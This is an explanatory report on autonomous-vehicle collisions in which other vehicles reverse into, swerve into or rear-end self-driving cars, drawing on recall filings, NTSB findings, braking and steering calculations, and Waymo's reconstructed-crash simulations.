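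Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

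### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car was travelling at about 10 mph, according to Autoblog (2023), and nobody was hurt. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software assumed that the front section was still moving forwards and that the rear would follow it, even though the rear was visibly slowing down, so the car braked too late.

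The software relied on earlier data about one half of the bus instead of its current measurements of the other half. The error came from a software release in January, and Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the collision.

Buses can be harder to predict than the average road user. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) reports that an existing predictor scored 1.51 for buses and 1.32 for all road users on Argoverse 2. The score, where lower is better, combines the average error with a penalty for giving the closest predicted path a low probability.

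In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, were turned to one side, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo approaching in that lane hit it at a low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither collision hurt anyone, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

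Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says that the software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the directions of the two vehicles did not match. The second collision also illustrates a risk of shared software, which is that every car in a fleet can repeat the same error until the company corrects it. When a human driver misjudges an odd-looking load, the next driver is no more likely to do the same. Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

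### Training software on rare behaviour

These repairs all followed collisions. Researchers are also trying to improve predictions of rare moves before they cause a crash, which requires finding suitable examples. Rao and colleagues use three measures: how badly an existing predictor performs, how short the time to collision is, and how irregular the vehicle's own motion is. A case can score highly on one measure and not on the others, since some rare moves are easy to predict and some common ones are dangerous. The researchers' method groups similar movements, updates the groups during training, and gives extra weight to difficult examples.

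On the hardest 1% of cases, this reduced prediction error by up to 28.8% compared with the best earlier methods. The improvement is useful but limited, since a reduction of that size would still leave more than 3.5 metres of a five-metre error. The tests used one driving dataset and one pedestrian dataset, neither designed to measure reversals or emergency swerves.

Prediction errors can also help locate rare events in unlabelled recordings. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) describes training software on normal driving, then looking for vehicles whose movements differ sharply from its predictions. Engineers can use these cases for testing or further training.

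Where recordings are too scarce, researchers create artificial examples. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of rare and dangerous scenarios, 62 of which generated new ones. A company can simulate as many reversing trucks as it wants, but adding them to the training data distorts the frequencies from which a predictor learns its probabilities. If one stopped vehicle in 100 reverses in the training data but only one in 10,000 does so on the road, the software may give an ordinary stopped car a 1% chance of reversing. Under the assumptions in the example above, the planner would then leave extra room at every traffic light.

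## When another vehicle reverses into a self-driving car

On 8 November 2017, a reversing truck hit an automated shuttle in Las Vegas. The shuttle had detected the truck 45 metres away and stopped about three metres short of it. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019) does not attribute the collision to sensor failure.

The shuttle, a battery-powered Navya Arma, was on its first day of public service, with seven passengers and an attendant aboard. It had no steering wheel or pedals, and it carried two stereo cameras and eight lidars, two of them on the roof with a view in every direction. The NTSB's list of sensors includes no radar, but the shuttle never lost track of the truck, so radar would have added little.

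The truck driver was backing a 38-foot trailer into an alley on the shuttle's left. As the trailer turned into the alley, the cab swung towards the shuttle, and the truck's right front tyre hit it. The driver had seen the shuttle turn into the street, knew it was automated and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He checked the cars parked along the street, glanced right and saw the shuttle halfway down the street, then looked left, where a pedestrian was in the alley. When he looked right again, the truck was hitting the shuttle. Investigators later sat in the cab and could see parts of a stand-in for the shuttle in the right-hand windows and mirrors.

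The shuttle's software had a fixed rule to stop three metres from any obstacle in its path. The shuttle began to slow 30 metres from the truck. When it was 3.1 metres away and moving at less than 1 mph, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. This switched off the motor and applied the brakes, so the shuttle could no longer move out of the way. The attendant and passengers waved at the truck driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. The hand-held controller, which worked the steering and the horn, was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. The attendant told investigators that he considered switching to manual control but had very little time. Keolis, the company that ran the shuttle, did not intend manual control to be used in emergencies.

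Jeff Zurschmeide, a journalist on board, wrote in *I was on the self-driving bus that crashed in Vegas* that there was "about 20 feet of empty street" (six metres) behind the shuttle. He thought most human drivers would have reversed into that space or at least honked, but the shuttle, he wrote, was not programmed to do either in response to an approaching vehicle. He suggested that Navya add rear-facing sensors if the shuttle had none, but its roof lidars already covered that direction, and either end of the shuttle could serve as the front.

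The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away for him to finish. A contributing cause was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Police cited the truck driver because the alley was one-way and he was entering through its exit. Keolis later told attendants to keep the controller at hand throughout each trip.

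The three-metre rule was more to blame than the probable cause suggests. Under it, the shuttle responded to a truck halfway through a turn as it would to a parked car. The driver had switched on his flashers and the trailer was entering an alley, so a person approaching from behind could have guessed that the cab would need room. The shuttle had more than 40 metres in which to choose a better place to stop.

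### Time and room to back away

Suppose a car is stationary and a truck five metres in front of it is reversing at a steady 1.5 m/s. The truck reaches the car in 5/1.5, or about 3.3 seconds. If the car backs away from rest with acceleration a, the time it needs to cover a distance s is

t = √(2s/a)

The car needs two seconds to move three metres from rest at 1.5 m/s². To finish the move before the truck reaches the place where the car was standing, it has 1.3 seconds to detect the truck's movement, decide and change gear.

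It can start later than that and still escape, because the truck has to cover the extra distance too. The car only needs to match the truck's speed before the gap closes. If it starts moving after a delay of D seconds, the gap at time t is

gap = 5 − 1.5t + 0.75(t − D)²

The gap is smallest one second after the car starts to move, when both vehicles are travelling at 1.5 m/s. At that point the gap is 4.25 − 1.5D metres, so the car avoids contact if it starts moving within about 2.8 seconds. The delays in the table are illustrative.

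| Who is responding | Delay before the car moves | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system that acts as soon as it confirms the movement | 0.75 s | 3.1 m |
| The same system, after waiting 1.5 s to see whether the truck will stop | 2.25 s | 0.9 m |
| Attentive driver who responds in 1 s, then takes 1.5 s to check behind and select reverse | 2.5 s | 0.5 m |
| The same driver, after looking elsewhere for 1 s | 3.5 s | None: the truck hits the car before it moves |

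In the second row, hesitation over the truck driver's intentions has used up most of the automated system's advantage.

The car also needs enough room to back up. It has reversed only 75 centimetres by the time it matches the truck's speed, but it must keep reversing until the truck stops. If the truck reverses a total of 12 metres, the car must reverse at least seven. In Las Vegas, the truck covered roughly three metres in the 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped, an average of about 0.3 m/s. Six metres of empty street would probably have been enough, though nobody knows how much further the cab would have swung.

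Before the self-driving car reverses, it must measure the distance to the nearest vehicle behind it and detect anything approaching. The space behind may soon fill, since a car coming up at 20 mph covers nearly 27 metres in three seconds. The self-driving car must also detect any cyclist or pedestrian who may be about to cross behind it, and any low object near the bumper. Sensors on every side supply most of this information before the truck moves.

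Even a car that senses everything around it may not have room to avoid a collision. Waymo's *Report 30270-15663* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes a garbage truck that turned towards a driverless Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco. The Waymo reversed to make room but had to stop for a car behind it. That car then backed up, and the Waymo reversed again and stopped. As the truck passed, it hit the front left corner of the stationary Waymo.

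### The risks of each response

Backing away is only one of the possible responses, and usually not the first to try.

| Response | What it requires | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further back | Recognising early that the other vehicle may reverse | Delays traffic; another driver may pull into the gap |
| Sound the horn | A driver who hears it and can stop | Noise; may startle or confuse other people |
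| Reverse | Clear space behind for as long as the other vehicle keeps coming | Hitting someone behind |
| Steer away | Clear space to the side and enough distance to turn | Moving into the path of other traffic |

Stopping further back is the safest of these responses. At 1.5 m/s, each extra metre adds 0.7 seconds, and the car can still use the other responses. The extra space also gives a truck driver room to finish the manoeuvre.

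Sounding the horn is the car's quickest response and needs no room to manoeuvre. If the horn sounds 0.3 seconds after the truck starts reversing towards the car, and the truck driver takes another 1.5 seconds to brake, the truck has covered 2.7 metres. It travels another 40 centimetres while braking at 3 m/s², and stops nearly two metres short of the car. But the truck driver may not hear the horn through a closed window, or may assume it is meant for somebody else.

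A stationary car can rarely avoid a reversing truck by steering away. To move two metres sideways and straighten up, a car with a turning radius of six metres has to travel about 6.6 metres forwards, towards the truck. A moving car has more options if it has left enough distance. *Video shows self-driving Waymo's impressive 1-second reaction* (Reid, 2025) describes footage of a Waymo driving at night when a car backed into its path. The Waymo honked and moved out of the way. The article gives no speeds or distances, so we cannot tell whether an attentive driver would have managed the same.

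In 2024 Waymo introduced a feature that makes its cars honk when another car reverses too close to them. The honking soon woke residents of an apartment building next to a San Francisco car park that the company had rented, where Waymos kept reversing towards one another. One resident said the honking peaked at about 4 a.m., according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions of honking among the parked cars.

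Waymo said it had not expected its cars to honk so often in its own car parks, and updated the software to keep them quieter there. The company also told CBS News that the honking feature had been "working great in the city", but did not say how many collisions it had prevented. A single honk does little harm, but across a fleet that encounters reversing vehicles all day, false alarms become a nuisance, and drivers who hear them often may start to ignore them.

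### What driverless cars did in five collisions

Another vehicle backing into a self-driving one is the third most common type of crash in the federal data (Wiacek, 2026, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*). Waymo's own crash narratives are short, but they describe what the car did. In each of the five 2026 cases below, the Waymo had no human driver and the company reported no injuries.

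The simplest case happened in South San Francisco in April. A Waymo was queuing at a red light when the heavy truck in front reversed into it. Waymo's *Report 30270-14849* (2026) gives the car's speed as zero and mentions no attempt to avoid the collision. It does not give the distance between the vehicles or describe what was behind the car, so the car may have had no room to move away.

In Los Angeles the same month, a truck drove through a junction and stopped on the wrong side of the road with its hazard lights on. As a Waymo turned left, the truck began to reverse into its path. The Waymo stopped and started to back away, but the truck hit its front. Waymo's *Report 30270-14850* (2026) describes the car as stationary just before the impact in its narrative, but lists it as backing at 1 mph in its data fields. Either way, the car had not moved far or fast enough to avoid the truck.

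In Phoenix in January, a car stopped in the lane ahead of a Waymo and then reversed. The Waymo backed away. The other car reversed again and stopped, and the Waymo moved forwards briefly and stopped too. The other car then reversed a third time and hit the stationary Waymo, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-13903* (2026). By moving forwards, the Waymo had given up some of the room it had gained. A driver who had just watched a car reverse twice might well have stayed back, and better sensors would not have changed the Waymo's decision.

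Also in Phoenix that month, a Waymo stopped beside a heavy truck in a car park with its hazard lights on. According to Waymo's *Report 30270-13682* (2026), the truck began a reversing turn into a loading dock. The Waymo backed up briefly and had stopped when the right side of the truck's cab hit its rear left side. The cab also caused the damage in the Las Vegas collision. Because the truck was reversing beside it, the Waymo might have done better to drive forwards than to back up.

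The fifth collision involved an SUV rolling backwards along a San Francisco street in June. A Waymo stopped for it and began to reverse, but the SUV hit its front left side. Waymo's *Report 30270-15346* (2026) lists the Waymo as backing at 5 mph. Both vehicles stopped briefly, and then the SUV rolled into the stationary Waymo again. When the SUV started to roll once more, its driver got out, so a horn could no longer have helped. The SUV then hit a second Waymo that had stopped behind the first.

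In four of these five collisions the car tried to back away, so Waymo's software has a response that the Las Vegas shuttle lacked. None of the narratives mentions the horn. The cars may have honked without effect, or the company may have left the horn out of the reports. The five cases also don't show how often backing away succeeds, because a car that escapes has no crash to report.

Human drivers cannot always avoid this kind of collision either, even when they see the danger and respond sensibly. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, reproduces a report about a self-driving car that stopped in a car park for a reversing vehicle. When the vehicle kept coming, the test driver took manual control and reversed, but the other driver still hit the front of the car and then drove away.

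A trailer can cause much the same problem when the vehicle towing it is moving forwards. In Atlanta in October 2026, a Waymo turning left into a one-way street stopped for a pickup that was coming the wrong way with a trailer, according to a federal report reproduced by The Machine Record. The pickup stopped beside the Waymo and then turned right, and the left side of the trailer hit the left side of the stationary Waymo. The Waymo's passenger was taken to hospital with alleged minor injuries. The back of a trailer can swing outwards behind its wheels in a tight turn, which is probably what happened here. To avoid the collision, the Waymo would have needed to predict the trailer's path separately from the pickup's and leave more room to the side before the pickup began to turn.

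### Automatic braking on the vehicle that reverses

A reversing vehicle can stop in far less space than the car behind needs to get away. Some ordinary cars now brake automatically if sensors in the rear bumper detect an obstacle and the driver does not brake.

The strongest evidence that this works is an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, described in *Park assist helps drivers avoid backing crashes* (2018). It covered 640 police-reported backing crashes involving General Motors cars and SUVs in 23 states between 2012 and 2015. The study compared crash rates per insured vehicle between cars with different equipment, adjusting for differences such as drivers' age and where they kept their cars.

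| Equipment on the reversing car | Reduction in its rate of backing crashes |
|---|---|
| Camera only | 5% (not statistically significant) |
| Parking sensors only | 28% (not statistically significant) |
| Camera and parking sensors | 42% |
| Camera, parking sensors and automatic braking | 78% |

With the camera and sensors together, 58% of the crashes remained. Automatic braking removed 62% of those, leaving 22% of the original number. This large extra benefit supports the explanation by Jessica Cicchino, the study's author, that braking helps because it does not rely on the driver to act. A camera helps only a driver who looks at the display. Only Cadillacs had the braking system, so despite the study's adjustments, some of the difference may reflect who buys and drives them.

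Insurance data show smaller reductions. Automatic rear braking cut claims for damage to other vehicles by 29% and to the policyholder's own vehicle by 9%, according to IIHS's *Most small SUVs perform well in rear autobrake evaluation* (2024). These figures are consistent with the earlier study because insurers' records do not separate backing crashes from other collisions, many of which rear braking was never meant to prevent.

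The systems work less well when the obstacle is at an angle or moving. In the institute's 2024 tests at 4 mph, the Mazda CX-5, Toyota RAV4 and Volkswagen Taos hit the target car, without slowing much, in every trial where it was at 10 degrees to their path. *Hit the brakes*, from the motoring organisation AAA, describes tests of four vehicles in simulated backing collisions. With another vehicle crossing behind them, they braked in 65% of runs but prevented a collision in only 2.5%, according to KRIS-TV's *Here's what happened when reverse automatic braking was put to the test*. They evidently tended to brake too late for crossing traffic. A self-driving car that has already stopped directly behind a reversing vehicle should be easier for these systems to avoid.

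Of the collisions described above, rear braking would have been most likely to prevent the Phoenix collision in which a car reversed in stages into a stationary Waymo. It would probably not have helped in Las Vegas, where the front of the truck swung into the shuttle. Three of the five Waymo collisions involved heavy trucks, which the IIHS studies do not cover.

Rear automatic braking was standard on 23% of 2023 models in the United States and optional on another 32%. The institute's affiliated data organisation estimates that, at the current rate of growth, most vehicles on American roads will not have it until nearly 2050.

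## When another vehicle swerves into a self-driving car or hits it from behind

A truck that reverses at walking pace gives the car behind it a few seconds to react, but a vehicle that crosses the centre line at speed may give an oncoming car only one. Shortly before contact, every manoeuvre open to the car ends in a collision. Robotics researchers call this an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, by Fraichard and Asama, introduced the term and defines it as a state from which a collision eventually follows whatever path the robot takes. Whether a car is in such a state depends on positions, speeds and the car's physical limits, not on what its sensors detect, so good sensing can help the car avoid entering the state but cannot prevent the collision once the car is in it.

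At high speed, a collision becomes inevitable much earlier. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning algorithms, describes a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h (62 mph) two metres from a large wall. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need about 48 metres to stop, so the collision became inevitable 46 metres earlier, unless the vehicle could have steered round the wall. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the same braking would stop it in 12 centimetres.

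A car often cannot tell at the time whether a collision with another vehicle has become inevitable, because the other driver may still brake or swerve back. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that abruptly swerves into the car's path. Goodall describes a car boxed in by a queue at a traffic light as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

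Researchers can check afterwards whether a collision was avoidable if they have a record of how the vehicles moved. The method in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) represents each vehicle as three circles and searches for a path that would have kept the car clear of the others without exceeding the grip of its tyres. If there is no such path, the collision was unavoidable from the moment at which the search starts. The search uses the other vehicles' actual later movements, so it may find an escape that no driver or software would have had reason to choose. It also keeps the other vehicles on their recorded paths, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a horn would have made another driver stop.

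### An oncoming vehicle crosses the line

Suppose two cars approach each other at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) each, and one crosses into the other's lane 1.2 seconds before impact. The car in the correct lane brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of D seconds. By the time of impact it has lost

8 × (1.2 − D) metres per second

| | Delay of 0.3 s | Delay of 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed lost before impact | 7.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
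| Speed of the braking car at impact | 14 mph | 26 mph |
| Closing speed of the two cars | 44 mph | 56 mph |

Both cars in the table still crash, but the first car's crash is much milder. The energy that deforms the vehicles rises with the square of their closing speed, so the faster response reduces that energy by about 47% compared with no braking, and the slower one by 12%.

The calculation leaves out the time that brakes take to reach full force. If deceleration builds up at 30 m/s³, as in the human data that Scanlon and colleagues used, the losses fall to about 6.1 and 0.6 m/s. The calculation also leaves out the slight delay in impact that braking causes. For the quicker car, these two errors roughly cancel out.

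A more important assumption is that the system brakes as soon as the other car crosses the line. Drivers often cross briefly to pass a parked van or a cyclist, and most of them move back. If the software waits half a second to check whether the other car moves back, the delay becomes 0.8 seconds and the self-driving car slows by only 3.2 m/s. That is twice as much as the slower driver manages, but less than half of what the car could have managed without the wait. If the software recognises the swerve before the other car reaches the line, the self-driving car slows by about another 0.8 m/s for every tenth of a second of extra warning.

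A crash in Los Angeles in September 2026 resembled this example. Shortly after 10 p.m., an SUV entered a junction at high speed, crossed three lanes and drove the wrong way towards a Waymo. According to Waymo's federal filing, report 30270-16670, which The Machine Record reproduces, the Waymo "began to slow to yield". The SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backwards into a streetlight. The SUV's driver was taken to hospital with alleged serious injuries.

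The narrative gives no speeds or distances, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the braking helped. It also does not mention steering. The Waymo was in the right-hand lane, and the streetlight stood on the kerb on that side, so swerving right would probably have taken the car onto the pavement.

Two months earlier, on 26 July, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo carrying passengers. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises Waymo's filing, report 30270-16028, and local news coverage. The pedestrian was seriously injured, one Waymo passenger went to hospital with an alleged moderate injury, and a second alleged a minor one. The account does not describe what the Waymo did before the impact. The first collision could in principle have been a useful warning,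 because a driver who has just hit somebody may well have lost control, but how useful would depend on how long the car then took to cross the road.

### Braking, steering and accelerating

A fast response helps steering even more than braking. At the sideways acceleration of 6.4 m/s² that Scanlon and colleagues allowed, a car that responds to the oncoming vehicle after 0.3 seconds has 0.9 seconds left and can move up to 2.6 metres sideways. A car that responds after one second can move only 13 centimetres. The first car could leave its original path entirely and avoid the crash, if it has that much clear space beside it. Both distances are upper limits, because steering forces take time to build up and the car must then straighten out.

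Braking and steering compete for the same grip. Engineers describe the limit with a friction circle:

√(braking² + sideways acceleration²) ≤ grip limit

If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, a car that steers at 6.4 m/s² has 4.8 m/s² left for braking. On a wet road where the tyres can provide only 5 m/s², the car could move only about two metres sideways in the same 0.9 seconds, even if it did not brake.

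Steering away also requires correctly predicting what the other driver will do. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) calculates the last moment at which a driver can comfortably brake or steer around a vehicle ahead. A car that steers left avoids a collision if its front right corner clears the other vehicle's rear left corner by a safety margin. But the calculation assumes that the vehicle ahead does not move sideways, and a vehicle that has swerved once may swerve again.

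Goodall considers an oncoming bus that veers into a self-driving car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. If it tries to squeeze past and fails, only a small part of its front hits the bus, and this kind of impact is more likely to injure people than a full frontal one. Braking in a straight line often appeals to designers because it makes the crash milder whichever way the other driver turns.

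Braking can lead to a rear-end crash, though, if another vehicle is close behind. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) associated deceleration with 49% higher odds of a rear-end crash for cars in autonomous mode. A car that monitors the road behind it can brake less sharply when a vehicle is close behind and there is enough room ahead.

Accelerating occasionally works better than either, for example when a vehicle approaches from the side and the car has nearly crossed its path. The gain is usually small. A car that needs another five metres to get clear takes half a second at 10 m/s, and accelerating at 3 m/s² saves about three hundredths of a second. At 5 m/s the same acceleration saves a fifth of a second, which might be enough to avoid the collision. Goodall notes that at motorway speeds, swerving while accelerating can sometimes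 be more effective than braking alone.

A collision in Mountain View, California, shows why a car that steers away from one danger needs to track everything else. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a passenger car moving abruptly from the left towards the lane of a Waymo test vehicle. The test driver took control and moved quickly into the right lane. A motorcyclist had just pulled out from behind the Waymo to pass on that side, and the Waymo's rear right bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider.

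According to Waymo's simulation of the incident, the automated system, which had been tracking both vehicles, would have slowed down and moved slightly within its own lane. This is one of the clearest public examples of the benefit of all-round sensing, but Waymo ran the simulation itself and published no speeds or distances. A human driver who had only braked would probably have avoided the motorcyclist too, so the software's advantage may have come as much from choosing the gentler manoeuvre as from detecting the motorcycle.

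Swerves from the next lane still cause collisions. In Phoenix in October 2025, an SUV ahead of a Waymo and to its right slowed and moved left without signalling, and its front left side hit the right side of the Waymo. In the federal narrative, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo continued straight, and there is no mention of an evasive move. The point of contact suggests the two vehicles were already overlapping. At that stage, braking might not have let the SUV in ahead, and the Waymo would have needed space on its left to move away.

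### A fast approach from behind

A vehicle approaching from behind is rarely hard to detect. At 20 m/s (45 mph), it takes 7.5 seconds to cover the last 150 metres. Predicting whether the driver will brake is harder, because for most of this time the vehicle's approach looks the same either way.

An ordinary driver who brakes at 3 m/s² would start about 67 metres from the stopped car, when they are 3.3 seconds from reaching it at their current speed. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² can start as late as 25 metres away, or 1.25 seconds, and still stop in time. In 1.25 seconds, a stopped car that accelerates at 3 m/s² moves only about 2.3 metres.

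The table shows what happens if the stopped car sets off as soon as the approaching car is a given distance away, and the driver behind never brakes.

| Distance of approaching car | Braking its driver would need | How far the stopped car gets | Closing speed at contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 m | 3 m/s² | 67 m | 0 (it just escapes) |
| 50 m | 4 m/s² | 17 m | 10 m/s |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | 9 m | 12.6 m/s |
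| 25 m | 8 m/s² | 3 m | 15.8 m/s |

To avoid the collision completely, the stopped car has to pull away when an ordinary driver behind it would just be starting to brake, so it would pull away from nearly everyone who drives up behind it. If it waits until the other driver can no longer stop, it can reduce the closing speed only from 20 m/s to about 16 m/s.

Pulling away early may also be more dangerous than staying put. In the second row of the table, the car has reached 22 mph by the time of contact and driven 17 metres, which at a red light could put it in the middle of the junction. There may be pedestrians on the crossing or another car just ahead. Steering doesn't help much at short range, because a car with a turning radius of six metres shifts sideways by less than half a metre when it moves 2.3 metres forwards on full lock.

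Moving forward helps most when the other driver brakes slightly too late. If that driver brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 metres away but needs 25 metres to stop, the car will hit a stationary vehicle at nearly 9 m/s. A stopped car that starts to pull forward within 0.3 seconds of the braking, and has just over five metres free ahead, avoids contact by about 30 centimetres. If it takes one second to start moving, the other car hits it at a closing speed of about 7.5 m/s. Few human drivers waiting at a light would be watching the mirror closely enough to try this.

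According to Phoenix New Times, a Waymo test driver in Chandler, Arizona, saw a vehicle coming up behind and tried to avoid a collision by pressing the accelerator to take over from the automated system. The system did not disengage in time, and the other vehicle, an unmarked police car, hit the Waymo and caused slight damage. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) noted around that time that automated vehicles had no mechanism to avoid being rear-ended by human drivers.

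Just before 3 a.m. one day in June 2026, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, in the right-hand of two left-turn lanes. A speeding SUV crossed two lanes and entered the Waymo's lane from behind. It moved right as it got close, and its front left side hit the rear right side of the stationary Waymo. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to report 30270-15547, reproduced by The Machine Record.

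The SUV's last movement suggests that its driver was trying to pass on the right. If so, dodging to the right would have put the Waymo further into the SUV's path. Pulling forward and to the left might have reduced the overlap, but the SUV's earlier movement to the left did not indicate which side the driver would choose.

A moving car has more ways to escape than a stationary one because it can change lanes without first gathering speed, but it may still be hit. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 May 2024, a car struck the rear left corner of a Waymo on the 10 Freeway in Los Angeles and then hit the central barrier. Waymo put the other car's speed at about 86 mph, in a 65 mph zone. If the Waymo was travelling at the limit, the other car was approaching it at about 9.4 m/s and would have taken more than five seconds to close a 50-metre gap. The Machine Record, which summarises report 30270-7681,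 describes no evasive move before the impact. Afterwards, the test driver took control and stopped on the hard shoulder. Here too, the other driver may have been trying to pass, and a lane change to the left could have made the crash worse.

Most rear-end collisions are much slower. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes eight in which another vehicle struck a Waymo that had stopped or was slowing gradually for traffic or a signal. In six of them, the relative speed was less than 6 mph. A stopped car can avoid one approaching at 2.5 m/s (5.6 mph) by setting off when the other car is about a metre away, provided it has room to keep moving until the other car stops.

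Cars in a queue rarely have that room. In December 2025, a Waymo was waiting in a line of traffic at a red light in Phoenix when the car stopped directly behind it moved forward and hit it. Platform Aeronaut reproduces the filing, report 30270-13279, which lists the Waymo's speed as zero. The other car was already so close that there was no long approach to detect. If it had started two metres back and accelerated at 1.5 m/s², it would have made contact in 1.6 seconds. A larger gap in front, which also protects a car from a reversing vehicle ahead, would have given the Waymo room to move forward.

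### Stopped cars hit by vehicles out of control

Some robot designers guarantee only that the robot will be standing still if a collision becomes inevitable. That protects people from the robot, but it does little for its passengers when another vehicle hits it at high speed.

On 16 November 2026, two Waymos were stopped at a junction in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV hit one of them at speed. According to Waymo's statement, summarised in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, the impact pushed the struck Waymo into the next lane, where it hit the other Waymo, and it also hit the vehicle behind. Wong's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026) reported that one person had life-threatening injuries, and local coverage identified this person as the SUV's driver. ABC15's *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with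 multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix* (2026) says the SUV collided with several Waymos, which may be a looser description of the same chain of impacts.

These accounts come from news reports and Waymo's statement, not from a federal filing, and police had no estimate of the SUV's speed. They do not describe the Waymos moving before the crash. The first Waymo had one vehicle behind it and another beside it, so it could hardly have backed away, and driving forwards would have taken it towards the SUV.

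An earlier collision in Los Angeles was even harder to predict. On 20 December 2024, a Waymo was first in line at a red light when an oncoming SUV ran the light and hit a car crossing the junction. The SUV then swerved to miss a pedestrian and hit the front of the Waymo and a stationary pickup, according to Waymo's report to the California DMV. If the Waymo had moved out of the SUV's path after the first impact, it might have ended up in the path of the swerve.

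In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 January 2026, a car ran a red light and hit a second car, and the impact sent both into the driver's sides of two Waymos, according to the police account cited in FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*. Software that expects vehicles to follow lanes is poorly suited to a car sliding sideways after a crash. Its motion depends on momentum and friction, which are fairly easy to calculate once the slide has begun, but by then a stopped car has very little time to move.

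### Swerves that did not end in a collision

Video from downtown Los Angeles shows a Waymo avoiding a swerving vehicle by moving into the space beside it. The Waymo was in a middle lane with cars around it when the light turned green. A driver overtook another vehicle in what appeared to be a bus lane and then braked hard. The vehicle behind swerved left towards the Waymo, which also moved left and avoided contact, according to KTLA's *Waymo robotaxi takes evasive action to avoid dangerous drivers in DTLA*. The Waymo then waited for both vehicles to leave. An attentive human might have reacted to the swerve just as quickly, but would have needed to know already that the space on the left was clear.

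On the 10 Freeway, an out-of-control car hit a wall and stopped in front of another Waymo, which steered around it (ABC7's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026)). Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the Waymo had detected the situation early. The Robot Report describes a 2022 video in which a driverless Waymo with a green light reacted in time to a truck running the red light.

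Dolgov posted all three videos, and companies tend to publish their successes. The videos show that the software can make these manoeuvres, but not how often it does so or whether an attentive driver would have failed. Simulations can compare the software with an attentive driver, and Waymo (2022) reported that its system performed as well as or better than the NIEON model in such tests.

Self-driving cars can also create the hazard. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a video from Austin in which a Waymo turned onto a road and appeared to cross the yellow lines, and an oncoming driverless Tesla swerved to avoid it. The account relies on an influencer's post, so it is weak evidence about what either system detected.

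Davies's *Watch this robot taxi avoid an accident like a human* describes a video of the escape that most resembles the oncoming swerve calculated above. A vehicle was heading directly for a Waymo, which flashed its lights, swerved onto the unpaved ground beside the road and kept control. The Waymo that met the wrong-way SUV in Los Angeles had a kerb and a streetlight beside the road instead.

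## Human crashes replayed with a self-driving car in simulation

Researchers can use counterfactual simulation to estimate how an attentive driver would have handled the same emergency as a self-driving car. They reconstruct a real event, replace one participant with self-driving software or a model of a human driver, and rerun the event. The method is also useful because fatal crashes are too rare to provide much data. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive more than 10 billion miles before crash records alone could show whether they prevent deaths.

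The researchers, all from Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where the company already ran a driverless service.

### From police file to simulation

The authorities supplied records for 92 of the 107 crashes, and one of those sites had since changed too much to use. For the other 91, an outside engineering firm used police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where they existed, the vehicles' data recorders to reconstruct how everyone had moved before the crash. The engineers did not know that the work was for Waymo or what it was meant to test.

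The researchers then limited the simulation to replacing drivers of cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. This left 72 crashes with 91 roles to simulate, 52 of them initiators and 39 responders. In a crash between two cars, the simulated Waymo took each driver's place in turn.

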